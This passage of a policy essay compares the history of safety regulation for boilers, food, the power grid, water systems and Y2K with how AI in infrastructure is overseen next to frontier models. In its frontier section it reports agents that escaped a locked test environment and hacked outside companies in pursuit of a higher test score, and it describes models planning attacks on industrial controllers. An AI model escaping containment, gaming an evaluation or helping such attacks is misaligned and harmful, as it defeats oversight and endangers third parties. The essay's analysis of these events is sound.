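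These rules came from the kind of committee Culpepper distrusts. California's two committees, which met in 1915 and 1916, included boiler makers, an oil company, an electric utility and insurers, but also unions, which the Dutch takeover committee had left out. California adopted the national code even though western manufacturers feared that eastern rivals would take their market. According to Cook, the state's largest manufacturer then built more boilers in three years than in the previous ten, at 30% lower cost. So low public interest doesn't have to produce weak rules, at least when workers have committee seats and a common standard helps the industry.

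South Carolina fits the theory of quiet politics much better. The National Board counts 20 boiler bills there over 30 years, none of which reached a full vote until 2005. Businesses that used pressure equipment opposed them, mostly without public argument, and legislators had little interest in the machinery. Supporters had no state accident figures to cite, because no law required anyone to report accidents. The bill that passed exempted all pressure vessels, which was what those businesses cared about most. After the bill cleared the state Senate, a boiler explosion killed an operator named Tommy Jarvis. His family lobbied for the bill until the governor let it become law without signing it. Claims Journal (2005) reported that this would leave Wyoming as the only state without a boiler safety law. The National Board campaigned for the bill, so it is not a neutral source, but it acknowledges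 that its own side failed to talk to the opponents.

### Meat, milk and the laws of 1906

Meatpacking was as ordinary an industry as boiler-making, but the public ate its products. Federal chemists had asked for a national food law since about 1880, and members of Congress introduced more than 100 food and drug bills over the next 25 years. In 1902, Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, began feeding volunteers preservatives such as borax. Reporters called the volunteers the Poison Squad, and the nickname helped his cause more than the experiments' results did.

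In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. A few passages about rotten and filthy meat horrified readers. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed that the plants were dirty, and he released their report in early June. On 30 June he signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act. The first required federal inspectors to examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards if the meat was to be sold across state lines or abroad. The second banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs.

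Publicity led to the food laws, as an explosion had led to boiler laws. No single mass poisoning preceded the food laws, and there is no reliable national count of earlier deaths from bad food. The role of publicity supports the explanation from risk perception. Sinclair made readers picture something disgusting in food they had already eaten, much as a leaked conversation can change how parents think about a chatbot. The case also suggests that a hazard can stop being mundane within months without anything new going wrong.

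Large meatpackers already valued inspection because European governments had restricted American pork, and they fought mainly over who would pay for it. The final act favored them by charging the cost to taxpayers and dropping a proposal to put dates on canned meat. In a 2006 paper, *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, the economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap tested several explanations of the food and drug act. They concluded that producers seeking an advantage over competitors, reformers who wanted safer food, and journalists with allies in government all contributed, and that the journalists mattered especially for the timing. Salience may therefore explain a rule's timing better than its contents.

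The 1906 laws were only partly aimed at the right risk. Sinclair had wanted to help the workers, but neither law protected them. Inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which catches visible disease but not most bacteria. The government did not require routine bacterial testing in slaughterhouses until 1996, three years after undercooked hamburgers contaminated with E. coli made more than 700 people ill and killed four children. Raw milk, which spread tuberculosis and typhoid, was mostly left to local authorities because much of it never crossed a state line. In 1908 Chicago became the first American city to require pasteurisation. Drug rules became stricter only after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. A 1938 law then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

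### The blackout of August 2003

A very obscure piece of software helped to black out much of north-eastern America on 14 August 2003. It ran in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and, according to IT World Canada, gave operators visual and audible signs of events on their part of the grid. Shortly after 2 p.m. it froze without any alert because two processes had tried to change the same data at the same moment. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the fault lay in a system of four million lines of code.

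Over the next hour and a half, several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. Operators had no alarms and were slow to believe the neighbours who telephoned them. Soon after 4 p.m. the overload spread through the network and cut power to about 50 million people. News reports linked around a dozen deaths to the blackout, but the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone. Most of these deaths happened at home or in hospital and appeared natural, so few people would have connected them with the control room failure in Ohio.

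The top recommendation of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) was that governments make compliance with reliability rules, then voluntary, mandatory and back it with substantial penalties. Utilities had set up their own reliability council, NERC, in 1968 after a 1965 blackout affected some 30 million people. By the late 1990s many in the industry, including NERC, wanted binding standards, but the necessary bills stalled in Congress. Congress finally authorized such standards in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. Under the act, an industry-run body drafts standards, a federal commission approves them or sends them back, and a utility that breaks one could be fined up to $1 million a day. The first 83 standards became mandatory in June 2007.

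As quiet politics would predict, utilities kept a large part in writing the rules. The standards still had force, and they followed from a thorough investigation. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributed the blackout to the people and organisations responsible for the alarm software and the trees, rather than to the software or the trees themselves. That finding led to rules on tree trimming, operator training and control-room tools, whereas a narrower inquiry might only have ordered one vendor to fix one bug.

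People remember the blackout, but the software fault at the centre of it, which occurred in a mundane infrastructure use, did not stay famous. If a learned model had been suppressing the alarms, the public might have reacted more strongly, but the useful rules would probably have been much the same.

### Cybersecurity in drinking water

Federal law addresses the computers that run American drinking water systems, although computers have not been blamed for any disaster there comparable to the 2003 blackout. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerabilities, including those of their automated systems. A 2018 law required them to repeat a similar assessment every five years. Neither law set minimum protections for the computers. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that more than 70% of the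 systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law.

The EPA tried to go further on 3 March 2023 with a memorandum about sanitary surveys, the audits that states already conduct of each water system, usually every three years. The memorandum interpreted existing regulations as requiring these audits to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology. Mitchell Williams, a law firm, reports that the attorneys general of Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged it in court on 17 April. The states argued that the EPA had made a new rule without public notice and comment. Two associations of water utilities joined the case. The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Fox (2023), who ran the agency's water office, informed the states in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* and encouraged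 them to review cybersecurity voluntarily.

The utilities objected to the audits without arguing that cybersecurity was unimportant. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) explains that national water associations considered the audits ineffective for this purpose and burdensome to utilities and states. MeriTalk reports a further objection, that suppliers would pass the costs on to consumers. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2023) said the surveys "are not the right tool for the job". This objection has some merit, because a sanitary surveyor trained to inspect wells and storage tanks may not recognise an insecure controller. AWWA instead proposed a body modelled on the one that writes standards for the grid. Bills to create it, introduced in 2024 and 2025, had not become law by the end of 2025.

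So of two infrastructures that both depend on old computers, one government imposed binding standards on the one that had suffered a disaster. But the two sectors also differ in other ways. One electric utility's mistake can black out its neighbours, which gives well-run utilities a reason to want rules for the others, whereas a water system's failure mostly affects only its own customers. Many of the roughly 50,000 community water systems are tiny and would find an expensive standard harder to afford. Congress passed a statute for the grid, but for water an agency relied on a broad reading of an old regulation and was delayed in court by a dispute over procedure. Some near misses in water also changed little. In February 2021, operators in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical, jump to more than 100 times its normal level. They corrected it before anyone drank the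 water, and officials later disputed whether a hacker had been involved.

The case supports the political explanation more than the risk-perception one. Organised operators opposed the rule and won, and few residents noticed. However, the operators won in open court with the help of elected state officials, rather than in a quiet committee. The history up to 2025 also doesn't show what a serious attack would have done, so the 2026 attacks on water systems are a better test than Oldsmar.

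### The year-2000 date fault

The clearest counter-example is the year 2000 problem, a fault in software that hardly anyone had thought about. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits. A program that subtracted 99 from 00 would calculate that minus 99 years had passed since the previous December, and might then cancel a pension, reject a delivery as out of date or shut down a machine as overdue for maintenance. The fix was simple but tedious. The New York Review of Books noted that, besides ordinary programs, about 50 billion microchips sat inside medical devices, plant controls and other equipment, and that it was nearly impossible to know how many would misread the date.

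Organisations spent heavily on fixing the Y2K bug before it had caused any disaster. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts the worldwide total at hundreds of billions of dollars. Power companies, hospitals and airports checked equipment that the public never saw. At the US government's request, NERC coordinated the checks on the electricity grid and ran drills in 1999. Advocates now want almost exactly this kind of scrutiny for AI in infrastructure, and in the Y2K case it did not require deaths or a general law ordering repairs.

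This was possible partly because the fault had a fixed date. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury's observation at the time that, unlike most economic disturbances, "the timing of Y2K is known precisely". Managers couldn't put off the work for another year without consequence, and reporters had a deadline to write about. Engineers also understood the fault and could test for it by setting a clock forward. By contrast, no one knows in advance when an unusual storm will make a dosing model go wrong, and engineers have no similarly well-understood fault to test for.

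Directors also risked liability. If customers or shareholders sued, directors who had ignored such a widely reported fault would have had a poor defence. American regulators expected listed companies to disclose their readiness. In 1998 Congress limited the use of such statements as evidence in lawsuits to encourage companies to share information, and in 1999 it restricted lawsuits over date failures. This exchange of legal protection for disclosure resembles the later bargain over security information, except that companies in 1998 knew the date on which a failure would become public, so they had little to gain from silence.

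Very little happened on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. Quiggin, an Australian economist, thinks most of it was unproductive or at least misdirected. *The misallocation of scepticism*, which he posted on a blog as John Q (2006), argued that a far cheaper approach, "fix on failure", would have been enough in most cases. The best evidence for his side is that countries and small businesses that had prepared much less also had few serious problems. According to Barton, the research firm IDC used this comparison to argue that companies had overspent. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, answered that IDC was looking at countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, whose economies depended less on technology.

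Others insist that the danger was real. Thomas (2017), who worked on the repairs, reports that a typical failure rate in manufacturing was about 15%, and that Heathrow Airport would have had to close if its lifts had failed. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compares the spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house didn't burn down. Some failures still occurred. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and sent 154 of them wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed for months, which is roughly what we would expect from the reporting funnel when a trusted system makes an inconspicuous error.

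Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different equipment. A machine that fails a date test may only print the wrong year on a log. Testing a hospital system or a grid controller in advance was sensible, but scrapping a working office computer was probably wasteful. Programs in countries that had done little may also have worked because vendors had already repaired them for richer customers, in which case comparing countries exaggerates how safe it was to wait. Quiggin notes in a later blog post, *Y2K*, that programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that fixed plenty of bugs, while most other people remember a false alarm.

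The episode matters for infrastructure AI because it shows that people can pay attention to invisible systems before anyone dies. It also shows that they can focus it poorly, since a general alarm did not help managers judge whether lift controllers needed more attention than office printers.

### How long the delays lasted

The length of the delay depends on the starting point, so the dates below show the time to the rule first from an early disaster or proposal, and then from the last major event before the rule.

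| Technology | Early disaster or proposal | Last event before the rule | Binding rule | Long delay | Short delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger steamboats | Aetna, 1824 | Moselle, April 1838 | July 1838, effective only from 1852 | 14 years, or 28 | Under 3 months |
| Factory boilers in Massachusetts | Hague Street (New York), 1850 | Grover factory, 1905 | 1907 | 57 years | About 2 years |
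| Food | Federal chemist's proposal, 1880 | *The Jungle*, February 1906 | June 1906 | 26 years | About 4 months |
| Power grid | Blackout of 1965 | Blackout of 2003 | 2005, in force 2007 | 40 years | 2 years |
| Water-system computers | Assessment law, 2002 | None comparable | No minimum protections by 2025 | 23 years and counting | None |

Decades of delay ended within months or a couple of years of a single event. In several cases a bill was already well advanced. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill before the Moselle exploded, and it passed the pure food bill days before *The Jungle* appeared as a book. Drafts of the grid law had existed for years, and South Carolina's Senate had already approved the boiler bill when Jarvis died. These events seem to have moved legislators to finish what others had prepared. At Hague Street in 1850, by contrast, there was no engineers' code to adopt.

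A disaster therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient to prompt action. The food laws and the year-2000 repairs came without one, and the Hague Street boiler explosion killed more than 60 people without leading to a boiler law. In the cases without a disaster, a vivid book or a fixed deadline held the public's attention instead. Infrastructure AI had neither in the years when chatbots became famous.

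The quality of the early rules seems to depend on whether anyone had worked out why the failures happened. In 1838 most steamboat engineers could not explain an explosion, so Congress resorted to threatening them with prison. By 1852 the government had circulated thousands of copies of its boiler research, and the new law required a pressure test that could find a weak plate. Knowing the cause also seems to have mattered for the rules on hidden cracks in lap seams and on tree-trimming after the blackout. If a plant keeps no record of what its model recommended, investigators could be unable to explain a future dosing failure, leaving regulators to write rules without knowing the cause, as Congress did in 1838.

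### Evidence from larger studies

Four histories are too few to establish a general pattern in regulation. They are well known partly because they led to famous rules, so they over-represent disasters that led to regulation. All except the worldwide date fault are American, and the division of power between Congress and the states explains some of what looks like a preference for regulating visible uses. A fair test would involve listing disasters or technologies first, then checking which ones led to rules.

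The political scientist Thomas Birkland came closer to this in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared the American response to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents over several decades. Attention rose after large events in all four fields, but the effect on policy varied widely. An organised group of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, which changed policy less despite doing enormous damage. This fits the difference between Hague Street and Brockton. It also suggests that water engineers who understood machine learning would matter more after an accident than the amount of news coverage.

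*Policy Shock*, a 2017 collection edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, examined oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in several countries. Governments' responses ranged from almost nothing to creating new agencies, and similar events led to different rules in different places. Neither book measures how many mundane uses went without rules because no event drew attention to them, which is the harder half of the question. A researcher could pick a dozen industrial technologies of the same age, record each one's deaths and exposure by year, and test whether public visibility predicts the date of the first binding rule after accounting for the number of deaths. The boiler records would be a good start, since insurers counted explosions in sawmills long before most states did.

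## The view that attention rightly follows the largest possible harm

Congress began inspecting steamboat boilers decades before most states inspected factory boilers. That order was defensible because a boiler on a boat was more likely to explode and killed more people when it did. Many people who work on frontier models similarly argue that AI scrutiny has ended up in roughly the right place. In their view, reporters and legislators may have noticed chatbots for poor reasons, such as a shocking screenshot, but the models behind the chatbots could do far more damage than a system that controls chlorine dosing.

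### The case for watching frontier developers

The argument starts from the size of the worst possible outcome. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned of AI dangers "with casualties potentially in the millions or more" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that reached its second edition in 2026, catalogues threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control over AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

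A waterworks can poison only the people it supplies. In 1993 a treatment plant in Milwaukee let through a parasite that made about 400,000 people ill and killed several dozen. So a model that controls dosing at a waterworks could do serious harm and still cause far fewer than a million deaths. The comparison is weaker for electricity, because a grid failure lasting weeks could stop hospitals, heating and water pumps across a region.

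An incident in July 2026 made frontier risks look less hypothetical. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he didn't say how likely this was.

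The case also rests on how quickly frontier models change. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now write most of the software at the biggest AI developers. A pump-scheduling model does roughly the same job from one year to the next, so a regulator who reaches it five years late will probably find a similar hazard, whereas frontier models will have become a different technology in that time.

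Staff at the leading developers seem to share this concern. In late July 2026 they published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, counts senior executives among the signatories, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also signed. The signatories explain that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown but, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

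Finally, there are few places to supervise because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas the United States alone has roughly 50,000 community water systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. A safeguard built into the model protects everyone downstream, including utilities that know nothing about the developer.

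In that November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow frontier development as a whole. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

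Amodei now favours slowing down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model would behave. He believes an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

A company that asks for rules invites suspicion about its motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

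It is fair to suspect AI companies of self-interest when they warn of catastrophe, since a leading company could gain from rules that hold back its rivals, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. But boiler insurers also made money from inspection, and they were right about hidden cracks. Some warnings also come from legislators, who can be wrong too but aren't in Anthropic's commercial position. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

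### The arithmetic of a rare catastrophe

The simplest way to compare a steady harm with a rare one is to multiply each possible death toll by its probability. Suppose that ordinary AI in infrastructure kills 200 people a year. Nobody has measured this, and the number is only for illustration. An event that kills a million people has the same expected toll when

annual probability × 1,000,000 = 200

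which gives a probability of 0.0002, or 0.02% a year. That is one such event every 5,000 years on average.

| Annual chance of a million-death event | Average interval | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 200 deaths from infrastructure AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 50 years | 20,000 | 100 times as many |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 2,000 | 10 times as many |
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | 200 | Equal |
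| 0.002% | 50,000 years | 20 | A tenth as many |
| 0.0002% | 500,000 years | 2 | A hundredth as many |

People who worry about catastrophe find this persuasive because the 0.02% threshold is so low. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at only one in 1,000 each year should still expect it to kill, on average, five times as many people as the infrastructure failures. Anyone who puts infrastructure first on these numbers must be confident that the chance is below one in 5,000, and it is hard to see what would justify that confidence.

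Confidence in a higher figure is just as hard to justify. No AI event has killed a million people in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. If the annual chance of such an event had been 2%, four years without one would have been about 92% likely, and if it had been 0.002%, almost certain. The evidence so far therefore hardly distinguishes between two probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, although the higher one makes catastrophe a hundred times as important as the infrastructure deaths and the lower one makes it a tenth as important. Ruling out an annual chance of 0.02% at the usual statistical threshold would take about 15,000 years without a catastrophe. Even that figure assumes that the danger stays constant, and Amodei and the letter's signatories believe it does not.

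The figure of 200 deaths a year is also a guess, and it matters just as much. If the true figure were 2,000, the break-even probability would rise to 0.2%. Better records at treatment plants and control rooms could produce a decent estimate of deaths from infrastructure AI within a few years, but record-keeping cannot produce a comparable estimate for an event that has never happened.

Some philosophers distrust this style of reasoning because a large enough imagined disaster can outweigh any real harm, however weak the evidence for the disaster. A sensible reply is to ask how the disaster would happen as well as how many people it would kill. In the July incident, agents escaped confinement and attacked outsiders without instructions, which are two of the steps that a loss of control would require, though the incident didn't show that a million people could die. Most imaginable disasters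 have no equivalent evidence behind them.

Even if one kind of use were expected to cause more harm, how to divide scrutiny would still depend on how much harm each extra inspector or test would prevent.

### How experts rank the risks

Because the probability can't be measured, researchers have asked experts to estimate it. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

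These five of the 24 risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
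| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The order is fragile, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. But the list is fairly good evidence for the view that frontier models deserve special attention, because dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks are mostly problems of very capable models. The panel can't have been repeating the position of frontier AI companies, since only about 4% of those who named an employer type worked at one, and nearly half worked at universities.

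The study provides limited evidence about mundane infrastructure. When Saeri and colleagues write that "AI infrastructure providers" are among the least vulnerable, they mean companies that supply computing power and data, not waterworks. The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors, placing information, finance and national security highest. But utilities shared one sector with shops, transport and warehouses, so an expert who was very worried about water but not about shops could not record the difference. Farming was similarly grouped with mining, construction and manufacturing. Saeri and colleagues associate the low rating of farming and manufacturing with low use of AI, which is a reason to expect fewer failures today but not less harmful ones.

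The closest of the 24 risks to a bad dosing model is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail under changing conditions. It wasn't among the five most severe, but one expert thought it could be catastrophic if fragile AI ran critical national infrastructure without a fallback. The same expert expected stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight to reduce the danger considerably. Engineers already know how to do all three, so this risk may be unusually easy to reduce.

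The severity scale was also too coarse to compare rare harm with steady harm. "Severe" harm covered anything from 100 to a million deaths. An expert who expected infrastructure AI to kill 200 people and one who expected it to kill 900,000 would have chosen the same level.

"Catastrophic" is even harder to interpret. It could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Several experts remarked that fraud or cyberattacks already cost enough to qualify, and one noted that a million software engineers losing a year's pay would too. The 21.5% therefore covers more than the chance that a million people will die. Reading it as only that chance would give about 4.7% a year and an expected toll of 47,000 deaths a year, over 200 times the illustrative toll from infrastructure. The toll implied by the experts' answers must be lower, by an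 unknown amount.

Saeri and colleagues admit that AI specialists aren't trained forecasters and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a study. They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though those tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which required around 800 million deaths.

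The argument from catastrophe holds even at the lower numbers. The most sceptical forecast in that range, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths by 2030, gives an expected toll of 80,000. At 200 deaths a year, infrastructure AI would kill 1,600 people in eight years, about one-fiftieth as many.

But a forecaster who writes 0.01% may just mean "very unlikely". If the true chance were 0.0001%, the expected toll would be 800 and infrastructure would come first. Good forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or years, such as elections. Nobody's track record shows that they can tell one chance in 10,000 from one in a million, and the ranking depends on that difference.

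The experts agreed more closely about who should act. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and standards bodies, and rather little to users and the public. Saeri and colleagues reason that the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one safeguard at the source can reduce many harms. Action by the businesses that use the model, they argue, could come too late or be too small. Attacks on utilities are probably the best test of whether such upstream supervision also protects infrastructure.

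### AI-aided attacks on water and power

In August 2026 US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reports that this type of device played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the time these attacks began, a British power plant shut down for four days after hackers broke in. The Telegraph attributed that attack to a group backed by Iran. A security specialist told Sabin they had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the American and British attacks, but there is no public evidence that AI helped with the British one.

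The damage was limited, and the power plant's shutdown didn't affect Britain's wider electricity supply. According to the experts Sabin interviewed, AI hasn't fundamentally changed how hackers enter such systems, but it reduces the time and expertise they need. An attacker once had to obtain an industrial controller or work through its technical manuals, and a model can now do much of that reading.

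The time AI saves attackers could matter a great deal for small utilities. Suppose a group of hackers needed six months to prepare an attack on one kind of controller, and AI cuts this to six weeks. The group can now prepare about four attacks in the time it used to spend on one, so attacking small towns, which are the least likely to employ a security specialist, could become worth the effort.

Research suggests that the most capable models could offer much more help than this. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. In 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos placed at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, which gives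 it a reason to stress the danger. The models also received information about their targets, and a plan isn't a successful attack. Still, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, so a determined attacker might get better results.

This supports upstream supervision in one respect. If three models are far better than the rest at planning attacks, their developers can protect thousands of utilities by refusing such requests and watching for misuse, which no water company can do on that scale. The wide spread between frontier models is also encouraging if safeguards explain some of it, but the success rates alone don't show whether a low-scoring model refused to help or lacked the skill.

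The test also shows a gap in that protection. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer can't monitor requests or withdraw the model later. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, slightly more often than any of the three weaker frontier models. The best American open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%, so a law that covered only American companies would miss the stronger one. Sabin doesn't identify the model that wrote the script used against American water systems, so we can't tell whether closer supervision of frontier developers would have prevented the attack.

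Slowing frontier AI development might still give utilities time to repair their defences before such skills become freely available, if the delay is long enough. A utility that must test each change on equipment it can't switch off may need a year to replace an exposed controller, so a delay of two or three months would help it little. A delay of a year or two, which Amodei says would be valuable for research, would help much more.

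The frontier developers don't expect supervision at the source to be enough. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* describes an open letter in which those two companies and more than 100 others said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-aided attacks. They asked every organisation to repair its most dangerous weaknesses, and asked AI companies to help infrastructure operators with money, training and access to their best models during major incidents. The letter contained no commitments or deadlines, but its advice works against any attacker. Disconnecting a controller from the public internet stops a hacker with an open-weight model as well as one with a frontier model or no AI at all.

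These attacks also provide very little evidence about the AI that utilities use themselves. An AI-written script can compromise a plant that uses no AI, because the target is an ordinary controller. The attacks are good evidence that frontier models can endanger infrastructure from outside, so scrutinizing those models partly protects infrastructure. They don't show that anyone supervising a frontier developer would notice a utility's dosing model drifting.

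### What supervision of developers cannot check

Much of the AI used in plants doesn't come from frontier developers. A utility or its supplier may train a demand forecast on ten years of local consumption and weather, using methods that predate chatbots. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI would never see that model, and a limit on how fast frontier models improve wouldn't affect it. On CISA's map of industrial networks, such predictive models are also typically closer to the pumps and valves than language models are. Supervision of frontier developers is therefore least relevant to the models whose wrong outputs would reach equipment most directly.

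Even when a plant uses a frontier model, testing the model doesn't show whether it suits that plant. Suppose a developer finds that its assistant gives a wrong procedure for only one in 1,000 questions about standard pump manuals. One plant using the assistant replaced a valve years ago but never updated its manual. The assistant reads the manual correctly and so gives the old, wrong instruction every time an operator asks about the valve. The developer couldn't measure this error, so only someone who knows the plant can find it.

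One of the Delphi experts similarly held the organisation that deploys an AI system mainly responsible for matching it to the task, and the developer responsible for explaining honestly what the system can do. A developer can hardly test its model on every valve in the country, but it can warn customers that it hasn't tested the model for giving operating instructions.

Supervising a model where it is developed has an advantage when many plants use it. If an update made an assistant confuse two units of measurement, plants in several states could receive the same bad advice at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many systems because they share a component, supplier or model. Inspectors visiting one plant at a time might treat each case as a local problem, whereas the developer could catch the error for all of them by checking the update before release.

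The same reasoning applies to suppliers that aren't frontier developers. If a company sells one dosing model to 300 waterworks, a fault in it can spread to all of them, but someone could also find that fault by checking the one company. If upstream supervision is a good idea because it is efficient, a regulator could use it for water software too. Amodei's proposals and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter concern companies whose models might cause a global disaster, so they leave out most of these suppliers. That is reasonable for rules about global disasters, but they can't replace checks on plant software.

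In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that preventing a disaster still matters most when the danger is existential. But Mengesha argues that even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and that developers' safety policies contain little guidance on what everyone else should do then. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios.

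One scenario might be the leak of a model skilled at cyberattacks. The developer would state whom it would warn and how soon, and a utility would state which remote connections it would close and how long it could run by hand. If the developer planned to warn only the federal government, but the utility expected a direct warning, the registry's staff could spot the mismatch before anyone needed the plans. Mengesha expects companies to resist because such plans cost money and limit their freedom, while most of the benefit goes to others.

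### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out ordinary harm

Critics of the argument from catastrophe often object that time spent on a disaster that may never happen leaves legislators, funders and reporters with less time for harms that are already happening. Strauss and colleagues made a version of this complaint when they blamed the shortage of research on deployed AI partly on a preoccupation with existential risk.

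Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read about AI as a threat to human existence became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the objection, which holds that each person has a fixed amount of worry, so a frightening story leaves less of it for other harms.

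The result is harder to apply to infrastructure. Most people have never heard of a dosing model, so they have no existing concern about one for a catastrophe story to displace. The experiments also measured worry, which isn't limited in the way that an institution's time and money are. A Senate committee that holds three hearings on frontier models has three fewer dates for anything else, and a foundation that funds work on those models has less money for other grants. A person could become more concerned about both kinds of harm while a committee dropped one of them from its calendar.

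Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, although it ranked only 20th of 24 for severity. This is a small hint that people who have to choose among risks, even specialists who expect catastrophes, don't go by severity alone. Overreliance includes ordinary dangers at a plant, such as an operator no longer questioning the model, though most of the experts were probably thinking of chatbots.

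There is also some evidence that attention to frontier models has spread to infrastructure. By October 2026 the White House, frontier AI companies and security organisations had all started programmes to help utilities defend themselves. Concern about what frontier models could do to a water system seems to have brought small waterworks more attention in a few months than two decades of warnings had. But this attention is focused on attackers, so an engineer sent to disconnect an exposed controller has no particular reason to ask whether the plant's dosing model still works after heavy rain.

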